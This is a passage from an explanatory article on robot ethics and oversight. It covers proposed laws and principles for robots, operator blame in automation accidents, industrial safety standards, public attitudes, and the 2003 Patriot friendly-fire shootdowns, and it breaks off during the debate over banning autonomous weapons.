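The third law covers the transfer of control between human and robot. For example, a robot's laser scanner may begin to fail while it is driving itself through a damaged building. If the robot simply switches to manual control, the operator may have to take over a moving robot before they understand its situation. In a smooth transfer, the robot would slow down or stop, report the fault, show what was nearby, and keep its collision protection on until the operator had taken over. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to identify in advance the situations that call for a transfer,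 and to plan the transfer as part of each person's job.

These laws don't require that humans always have the final say. For example, an aircraft's software may refuse a pilot's command that would make the plane stall, because there is no time to discuss it. Murphy and Woods also noted that, ironically, a more autonomous robot needs to be better at coordinating with people.

Like Asimov's laws, the replacement laws depend on the robot recognising people. A robot that cannot do this reliably cannot tell a police officer from someone in a similar jacket, and Murphy and Woods acknowledged that the second law would require a great deal of research. In the meantime, a password or an identity badge could help with identification. The first law is more practical, but the "highest" standards are hard to identify for a new kind of robot that has no standards yet. The laws also had no means of enforcement.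 Murphy and Woods offered them to stimulate debate and guide research.

### The British principles

British researchers reached similar conclusions independently of any single design or incident. In September 2010 two research councils, which distribute public money for research, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group's principles appeared online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them formally. In shortened form, they are:

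1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make a robot's machine nature transparent.
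5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) explains that the first three principles were meant to correct Asimov's laws one by one. Joanna Bryson, who helped draft the principles, recalls that officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics worried instead that companies and governments might present the robot as the responsible party.

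The exception for national security was a compromise. In *Revisiting Asimov* (2011), Alan Winfield, another drafter, called it the part he was "least happy with". He explained that armed robots were already in use, and that the group hoped people who worked on them would accept the other principles instead of rejecting the whole list.

The commentary on the principles gives the example of a robot that watches over a frail person. The robot might usefully send data to a hospital all day, but its designer has to weigh this against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. Boden and colleagues suggest an off-switch and limits on how long anyone keeps the data. They also removed a phrase that would have let owners give robots "self-defence" capabilities, such as a built-in taser to deter thieves. Murphy and Woods's law on self-protection doesn't conflict with this, because they meant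 reflexes such as stopping before a collision.

For the fifth principle, the group favoured a system like Britain's for cars. Every car has a registered keeper, so someone whose property is damaged by one can trace whoever is responsible. The United States began to register small drones in a similar way in December 2015, and Britain followed in November 2019.

### Are robots just tools?

In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), the roboticist and psychologist Tony Prescott objects that the principles go from describing most robots of the time to claiming what robots must always be. He agrees that most were little more than tools, but argues that a robot could also be a companion, and that nobody knows whether future machines might have real emotions or intelligence. He separates what robots are from how people see them, which gives four possibilities.

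| | People see robots as tools | People see robots as having a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are only tools | The main risk is deceptive design | People may form attachments even to an honestly designed robot |
| Robots have significant mental capacities | People may mistreat them without realising it | People have to learn to live alongside them |

Prescott thinks the British principles deal only with the top left-hand case. In the top right-hand case, making the machine's nature transparent may not help much. He cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched simple shapes move around a screen described them as characters with motives. Carpenter's research also suggests that transparency may not help much, because she found that bomb-disposal technicians became attached to their robots even though they knew the robots were machines.

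Bryson replies that the principles are about how to fit present robots into existing law, and don't try to settle what is possible. Robots are things that people make and own. Since owning a person is wrong, she argues, people should not make robots to which they would owe the duties they owe to persons. If a future machine did have a different nature, telling users so would still satisfy the fourth principle. She thinks it is an open question for experiment whether people must be deceived about a robot to become emotionally attached to it. People become attached to characters in novels without being deceived.

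Bryson's reply is convincing on who should be held responsible for the robots of 2011, since none of them could have paid compensation or defended itself in court. It answers Prescott's concern about attachment less well, because a user who knows that a robot is a machine may still spend too much money on it. It also depends on manufacturers being able to tell when they have built something that can suffer, and Prescott argues that they might not notice. Both had an interest in the dispute, as Bryson helped write the principles and Prescott was a director of a company that developed companion robots.

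Others criticised the principles on different grounds. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, points out that what counts as safe depends on the task, and that it can be hard to define a robot's task within a larger system. A camera drone may fly safely, for instance, but its pictures may still lead a rescue team to the wrong house. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017) considers the principles better suited to existing technology than to future technology.

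### What people concluded from the need for operators

Writers who agreed that robots depended on operators drew at least four conclusions from it:

- Rules should bind people, because a person is in charge.
- Machines need built-in limits, because that person may be slow, tired or cut off.
- Societies should write rules early, because operators will eventually withdraw.
- Machine ethics is premature, because robots decide so little for themselves.

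Someone could accept the case for built-in limits and reject the claim that machine ethics is premature, or the reverse.

### Blaming the nearest operator

It is easier to see why rules should bind people when a robot has an operator, but the argument also holds for robots without one. A Roomba cleans without an operator, yet its manufacturer is still responsible if the battery catches fire. The British principles apply to both kinds of robot. Deciding which people should be responsible is harder, because the operator is the most visible but may have had little control.

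*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, developed the idea from accidents outside robotics.

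A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left. The operators thought there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

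Another was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The software would normally have prevented this, but it had switched that protection off because the sensor readings were no longer reliable. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Elish notes that the autopilot had worked correctly under the certification rules, because it handed over control as designed, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

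Operators do not always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses because of faulty software, and the press attributed the overdoses to a computer error. Elish suggests that the press did so partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the public heard about it, and partly because the technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong.

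Two years after Elish posted a first version of her paper in April 2016, a Volvo test car driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to identify the woman correctly. At 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 25 metres away, the software calculated that emergency braking was necessary. But Uber had disabled both the software's emergency braking and the Volvo's own automatic braking while the software was driving, and had not programmed the car to warn the driver.

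The investigators concluded in 2019 that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two to one. The remaining driver had the kind of uneventful monitoring job Bainbridge had warned about. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

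Elish chose well-known accidents that illustrate her idea, so her examples can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. She also deals mainly with public perceptions in the United States, not court judgments. But researchers can also blame operators when they record robot failures. For example, researchers classed three drone failures after Hurricane Ian as human error, although a software bug had started them.

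Rules therefore have to cover more people than the operator. An American aviation rule makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, which is simple to apply but gives the designer of a confusing cockpit little reason to improve it. The recorders that Murphy and Woods recommended would help, because investigators could see what the operator saw and how much time there was to react. Publishing each cause of a failure, instead of choosing one, would also make it harder for a manufacturer to blame its operators for the whole failure.

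### Limits that do not wait for the operator

Predator crews had to work with a signal delay, and Quince's operators lost contact with their robot. A limit built into the machine doesn't depend on the operator's reaction time or on a radio link. A robot with guarded motion only needs to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and doesn't have to understand why hitting someone is wrong.

In 2009 Murphy and Woods complained that robots often still lacked simple lost-link behaviour, such as returning home when the signal failed or stopping if satellite positioning failed. Such functions are now common on consumer drones. Their complaint was fair, because interrupted communications were a known problem and the fix cost little compared with a lost robot.

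But no single response is safe everywhere. Stopping protects a PackBot in an empty street, but Waymo's cars blocked traffic when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut. A rescue robot may need to push through debris that guarded motion treats as an obstacle, so Murphy and Woods would let the operator override the limit with an explicit order. Built-in limits can also fail. A software fault kept the Fire Scout helicopter from returning to its airfield, and the pilots of Flight 447 lost their protection against stalling when they needed it. These limits reduce how many emergencies people have to handle, but someone has to test them and plan for when they don't work.

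### Safety standards for factories and homes

In practice, the limits on most robots came from safety standards. The main standard for industrial robots was ISO 10218, revised in 2011. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including the tool on the end of the arm, the fence and the conveyor belt. This division matters because an arm that is harmless when empty becomes dangerous with a blade attached.

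Opening the gate in the fence around a factory robot arm triggered a protective stop, which halted the robot but kept its place in the program so that it could resume. An emergency stop let anyone nearby halt it by hand. When a technician had to program the robot from inside the fence, reduced-speed mode limited its tool to 250 millimetres a second. The technician also had to hold a three-position switch halfway in. The robot stopped if the technician let go of the switch or squeezed it hard, because a frightened person may do either.

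If light beams are used instead of a fence, the installer has to place them far enough away for the robot to stop before anyone can reach it. A related standard, ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance as

*S* = *KT* + *C*

where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the time between detecting the person and the robot coming to rest, and *C* allows for how far someone could reach before the beams detect them. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a stopping time of half a second and an allowance of 0.85 metres, the beams must be at least 1.65 metres from the danger. A robot that took a full second to stop would need 2.45 metres. This is a similar idea to guarded motion, except that here the person is moving towards the robot.

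The 2011 edition also described four ways for people and robots to share a space. The robot could stop while a person was inside, move only when the person guided it by hand, slow down and keep its distance as the person approached, or limit its force so that a collision would not injure anyone. A 2016 supplement added force limits for the last method. For example, a robot could press a person's hand against a surface with up to 140 newtons, but their face with only 65.

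ISO 13482 (2014) dealt with personal care robots, which have to come close to people to be useful. It covered mobile servants, machines worn on the body to help people move, and machines that carry people. It excluded toys, medical devices, military robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers had to consider the hazards of wrong autonomous decisions as well as familiar dangers such as trapped fingers and faulty batteries. The first product certified under it was Panasonic's Resyone, a bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair, which shows how broadly the standard used the word "robot".

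In 2025 ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218. They incorporate the limits on force and add requirements for cybersecurity, since a hacker may be able to switch off a robot's protection. They also treat collaboration as a feature of a particular use of a robot, not of the robot itself. ISO has been working on a new edition of ISO 13482 that extends it from personal care robots to service robots in general.

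ISO's standards are voluntary, but the law can give manufacturers a strong reason to follow them. Under the European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006, a manufacturer had to assess the risks of a machine before selling it. A machine that followed an officially recognised standard was presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive in January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a supervisor stop and restart them remotely or move them to a safe position. The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for industrial robots, so inspectors rely on general rules about guarding machinery and on employers' duty to keep workplaces safe.

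A 2024 European directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, also makes clear that software counts as a product. Someone injured by a robot's faulty program can therefore claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. This fits the British group's view that a robot is a product.

Fences and protective stops have not prevented every death. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The count doesn't show how many deaths the standards prevented, because it includes no comparison with unprotected robots. It suggests that the danger was greatest when someone had a reason to go inside the fence, where safety depends most on training and on switching the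 power off.

### Rules for the time when operators withdraw

In June 2012 The Economist put robot ethics on its cover under the title "Morals and the machine". As quoted by Telos Press, its leading article argued that robots would end up "making life-or-death decisions in unpredictable situations" as they became smarter and more widespread. It said society should prepare for this before operators withdrew. According to Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012), the article began with HAL, the spaceship computer in the film *2001*, which tries to kill its crew because it cannot reconcile two of its instructions.

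A post on the online forum LessWrong, *robot ethics link*, summarizes three recommendations from a magazine. The first is that designers might have to avoid neural networks, because these make it hard to tell whether the programmer, manufacturer or operator was at fault for a bad decision. The second is that a robot's ethical judgments should seem right to most people. The third is that engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers should work together.

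As predicted, operators have withdrawn from some robots, but so far not from others. Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, which California's 2012 law had already provided for. But surgeons still control almost all surgical robots, and humanoid robots sold for housework have brought in new remote operators. A rule that assumed all operators would be gone by a certain date would therefore have suited taxis better than surgical robots.

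The advice on neural networks has held up less well. Developers now use them throughout driverless cars and household robots, because older methods could not cope with such varied surroundings. Records have proved a more practical way to establish fault. After the Uber crash, investigators used the car's data to reconstruct what the system had detected in the last seconds, and when. That was enough to identify several of Uber's own decisions, even if nobody could fully explain why the machine-learning software had classified the pedestrian as it did.

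BioEdge's *Work for unemployed bioethicists?* objected that people had not even agreed on standards for bioethics, so a widely accepted ethics for robots was unlikely. This is a problem for the proposal that robots should make judgments most people would accept, but much less so for rules about who must keep records, hold insurance or register a machine, since people who disagree about bioethics can still agree on those rules.

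### Where Europeans wanted robots banned

Writing rules early also means asking people about machines most of them have never used. The European Commission's *Eurobarometer 77.1* (2013) surveyed 26,751 people in 27 countries in February and March 2012. The interviewers described a robot as a machine that could help people without constant guidance, so the answers are weak evidence of what people thought about machines steered by joystick.

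Seventy per cent of respondents had a positive view of robots (European Commission, 2012). *Robots Like Me* (Wachsmuth, 2018) reports that only 23% had a negative view, yet 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Thirty-four per cent wanted a ban in education, and *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* reports that 27% wanted one in healthcare.

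British respondents held similar views. Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots* compares where they wanted robots banned with where they thought robots should be a priority.

| Use in the UK | Wanted a ban | Thought it a priority |
|---|---|---|
| Care of children, elderly and disabled people | 61% | Not listed |
| Education | 30% | Not listed |
| Healthcare | 30% | 18% |
| Leisure | 12% | Not listed |
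| Domestic use | 11% | Not listed |
| Search and rescue | Not listed | 36% |
| Space exploration | Not listed | 45% |
| Manufacturing | Not listed | 57% |
| Military and security | Not listed | 64% |

People seem to have objected less to dangerous robots than to robots in close relationships with vulnerable people. In Britain, military and security work was the most popular priority for robots, although it was the use most likely to involve killing. Across Europe, 69% of people would have felt uncomfortable having a robot walk their dog, according to *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*.

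The same paper reports that 87% had never used a robot, at home or at work. Among those who had, 88% viewed robots positively, compared with 68% of the rest. Experience may have made people more favourable, but people who already liked robots were also more likely to buy one. Few respondents could have met a care robot, so the 60% is better evidence of what worried people than of how they would react to a particular machine. Respondents could also have taken "care" to mean anything from lifting a patient to comforting a child.

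Lawmakers did not follow the majority, and two years later ISO 13482 set safety conditions for personal care robots instead of excluding them. A safety standard can prevent injuries such as a crushed hand, but it cannot address the objection that a child or a dying person should have human company. The British principle against deceiving vulnerable users comes closer to addressing it.

Attitudes have since moved in more than one direction. European Scientist's *Europeans are becoming more sceptical of robots* describes research that found growing scepticism, especially about robots doing human jobs. In a later survey of about 1,100 people, *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, 58.2% somewhat agreed that robots for healthcare should be promoted. The question didn't cover bans or looking after children, so the figure doesn't show that the majority in 2012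 have changed their minds.

### Was machine ethics premature?

Winfield was sceptical in 2011 about building ethical judgment into robots. A reader of his blog had argued that a robot free to choose its own methods would need moral standards to check them against. Winfield replied that being safe is not the same as being ethical. Engineers knew reasonably well how to make a machine safe through good design and rigorous testing, he said, but they were far from able to make one behave ethically. He compared autonomous robots to domestic animals, which people expect to be safe but not to make moral judgments.

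Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* took the opposite view, that society must either give autonomous robots some capacity for moral decisions or stop giving them more kinds of work. The argument for this, also published in Philosophy Now, is that designers cannot always predict how a system will act in new circumstances. But the magazine admitted that the field had so far produced mostly philosophy and a few experiments.

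In one of those experiments, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson, who made the case for ethical robots in Scientific American, programmed a small humanoid robot to remind a patient to take medicine. If the patient refused, the robot weighed the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing a dose against the patient's right to decide, then chose whether to accept the refusal, ask again later or tell a supervisor. The Andersons derived the principle for this choice from cases on which ethicists agreed, and the robot could apply it only because people had already reduced the situation to a few numbers.

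Winfield later tried something similar. He and his colleagues built a small robot that predicted the consequences of its possible actions and moved to stop another robot, which stood in for a person, from falling into a hole. It did this well when there was one robot to save. When two headed for the hole at once, it kept changing which one to save and took so long that both fell in during 14 of 33 trials. This result supports his judgment that such robots were not ready for use, but also revealed a specific fault that engineers could work on.

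Dependence on operators was never a good reason to put off that research. Some robots had operators for liability reasons, so the presence of an operator didn't show what the software could have learned to do. Robots without operators already acted on choices with moral consequences, which their designers had made in advance. For example, when programmers decide how readily a driverless car should brake for a shape it can't clearly identify, they are weighing the risk to a pedestrian against the risk of a collision from behind.

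Asimov's laws eventually helped inspire the rules for a real system, AutoRT, which Google DeepMind described in January 2024. AutoRT used a language model to suggest tasks for robots in the company's offices. The developers gave the model a "robot constitution" that told it to reject tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months the system ran as many as 20 robots at once and collected 77,000 trials. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a set limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch stayed within sight of them.

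## Rules for weapons that can fire without an operator's command

A few weapons of the early 2010s could fire by themselves once someone had switched them on, unlike the Predator drone, whose crew had to choose a target and pull the trigger to fire a missile. Most of them protected ships, bases or towns from missiles and rockets, which can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

### Automatic weapons in service

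The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun used as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for targets, picks out the threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit them. The crew decides when to turn this mode on and can stop the gun. Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds. Reading a display and approving each burst could easily take a sailor most of that time.

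The crew can also set Phalanx to wait for an order to fire, but an order can be wrong too. During a 1996 exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri fired its Phalanx at a target towed by an American A-6 and shot down the aircraft. Both airmen survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order too early.

Israel's Iron Dome, which entered service in 2011, launches small missiles at incoming rockets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. According to most accounts, a soldier has to approve each launch, although according to some, the system can launch without approval. Israeli towns close to Gaza get about 15 seconds' warning, so the soldier has little time to check the software's prediction.

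The SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by South Korea's Samsung Techwin, was unusual because its targets were people. It used cameras and heat sensors to watch the border with North Korea, and it could demand a password from anyone who approached. Accounts conflict over who decided whether to shoot. A Samsung engineer told IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a person should normally decide, but the magazine added that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could decide itself. In 2010, while South Korea was testing the gun on the border, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that it could not fire automatically. The company may have removed the automatic mode, or the spokesman may have been describing how soldiers used the gun. There is no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone on its own.

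### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles, has killed people on its own side. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

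John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects would be flying. Patriot covers lower airspace that is full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles were too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. In Hawley's view, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it came to rely on the mode.

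On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

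The Tornado was descending to land, and its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles in the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had also failed, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

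The UK Ministry of Defence listed the crew's training and the Army's firing doctrine among the contributory factors. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. British investigators thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if this crew had waited. The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed its procedures and believed it was defending itself.

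The British list of factors includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation". Here "autonomous" means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it had no operators. A US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised against "autonomous fire units", possibly using the word in the same sense, and separately recommended manual operation.

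After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before another launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and detected the F/A-18 instead.

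A human was therefore involved in both launches. The crew that fired on the Tornado decided to fire because they trusted a wrong classification. The tactical director gave an order without realising that it would fire a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and an operating method that did not suit the war. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic because its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot had nine ballistic missiles to engage, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

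Patriot's errors were rare, but they made up a large share of its engagements because Iraq fired few missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500, but US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in total, so 18% of them were against their own side. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two errors, the share would have been about 0.2%. A crew trained to expect that many missiles would have had good reason to trust the system, but should have been much more suspicious of it when there were so few.

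Hawley's inquiry found that the crews were poorly prepared to question the system. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses, which consisted largely of drills, did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the inquiry, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Laboratory experiments had found similar problems with people who only watch a machine. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

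Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he had some interest in being proved right. But British investigators also criticised the training and the trust in automation, and the Board recommended giving operators more control. The full reports remain classified, and the Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine Iraqi missiles did any damage.

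After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first, so this added human control effectively took Patriot out of the war. There happened to be no more missiles to intercept.

### US Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, one of the first national policies on the subject. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

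- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find and rank possible targets, as long as a person chooses among them.

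The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so the rule doesn't require a human in the loop, although journalists have sometimes reported that it does. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but American diplomats later explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

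A military service needs approval from three senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before developing a new autonomous weapon and again before putting it into service. The officials consider whether the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot complete an attack within set limits of time and place, and whether it complies with the laws of war. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

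Three groups of weapons are exempt from this review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles from sudden or very heavy attacks, and weapons that use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment. The defensive exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets. The table applies these rules to several weapons as if each were a new American design.

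| Weapon | Category in 2012 | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, with a crew choosing the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base from missiles | Human-supervised autonomous | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Human-supervised autonomous | No |
| SGR-A1, if it could choose to shoot a person | Autonomous, possibly supervised | Yes |
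| Drone that searches an area and picks a vehicle to attack | Autonomous | Yes |

Both ways of using Patriot that led to deaths in 2003 would be exempt, though exempt weapons still need realistic testing, trained operators, and controls that clearly show what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off. A control station that met the last requirement might have warned the tactical director that readying a launcher would fire it. But Hawley says that air defence units had worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which had made little difference. Nobody had clearly defined it, and people were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the controls.

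The directive also prohibits an uncrewed vehicle carrying a semi-autonomous weapon from selecting targets that nobody has approved if it loses contact with its operator. Newer Ukrainian drones, which steer themselves to a target after their pilot has marked it, could satisfy this rule as long as they don't look for a different target after losing their signal.

The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. The new version keeps the main definition and the phrase about appropriate human judgment. It adds the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 and sets up a working group to help officials with reviews. It also extends the defensive exemption from review to supervised weapons used only to protect uncrewed vehicles, but a drone that hunts for targets must still be reviewed.

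In December 2023, Congress passed a law requiring the department to report changes to the directive. A law passed a year later requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The argument over a ban

Two days before the Pentagon issued its directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, including those that a human supervises too loosely to make a real difference. *Losing Humanity* treated Phalanx and Iron Dome as forerunners of such weapons.

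Their main legal argument concerns distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. Many fighters don't wear uniforms, so a soldier often has to judge what someone intends to do. Human Rights Watch imagined a mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise a frightened parent and a game, while a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it. The organisation made a similar argument about proportionality, which forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. What counts as excessive depends on circumstances that nobody can fully list in advance.

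Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought engineers could build some of these rules into a weapon. With money from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor", which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's software proposes an attack and passes on what its sensors have found about the target and its surroundings.
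2. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions taken from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders require the attack. An attack that is merely allowed does not go ahead.
4. It estimates how much each available weapon and aiming point would harm civilians, and looks for a combination that keeps this within a limit set by the target's military importance. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
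5. If the proposal has passed every check, the governor lets the robot fire.

Arkin also proposed a component that would restrict the robot's weapons after it had done more damage than expected, and another that would make an operator explicitly accept responsibility before a mission. He tested the governor in simulations, including one based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone filmed Taliban fighters gathered for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery.

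Arkin's simulation showed that software can apply a rule once it has the facts, but in the toy-gun example the facts are hard to establish. The governor relied on other software to recognise fighters, and the simulation supplied this information. A governor on the Patriot battery would have received the false information that an anti-radiation missile was approaching. It would probably have approved the shot at the Tornado, since the laws of war don't forbid shooting down a missile. Vision software has improved greatly since 2009, but recognising a rifle in a picture is still much easier than judging whether its owner intends to use it.

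Arkin replied that human soldiers are not very good at this either. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot has no comrades to avenge, and it can wait until someone shoots at it, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Arkin argued that a robot only needs to behave better than people in the same situation.

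Human Rights Watch accepted that robots would not act out of fear or anger, but objected that they would not feel compassion either. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator with robots would not face such refusals. Neither side could measure whether the absence of fear and anger would matter more than the absence of compassion. Arkin had figures for human misconduct but none for robots in combat, and nobody counts the people soldiers decide to spare.

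Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, considered both arguments in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He agreed that robots might save lives in some situations. But he doubted that it could ever be right to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if it made fewer mistakes, because a human should at least have made that decision. This objection will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths, and Heyns did not claim to have settled the matter. He asked states to adopt national moratoria on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots while an expert panel studied them.

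Like Heyns, Arkin supported a moratorium. He wanted it to last until such robots could be shown to outperform soldiers, whereas Heyns thought there might be a reason never to lift it.

Some lawyers opposed a ban. Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers could still be lawful in a desert or at sea, where there might be no civilians. Existing law already forbade using it in a city. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman added that weapons would become autonomous one function at a time, so it would be hard to define in a treaty how much autonomy to ban. They also expected some countries to ignore a ban.

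Patriot's history supports both Schmitt and Human Rights Watch. Its automatic mode made sense against a heavy missile attack but was dangerous among thousands of friendly aircraft, which fits Schmitt's argument about setting. But the Army first told crews not to use that mode, then used it anyway because it was available and seemed to work. Human Rights Watch feared this pattern, in which a country buys a weapon for one setting and later uses it in another.

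### Who would be responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a different reason for prohibition in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, and he considered three candidates for who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone.

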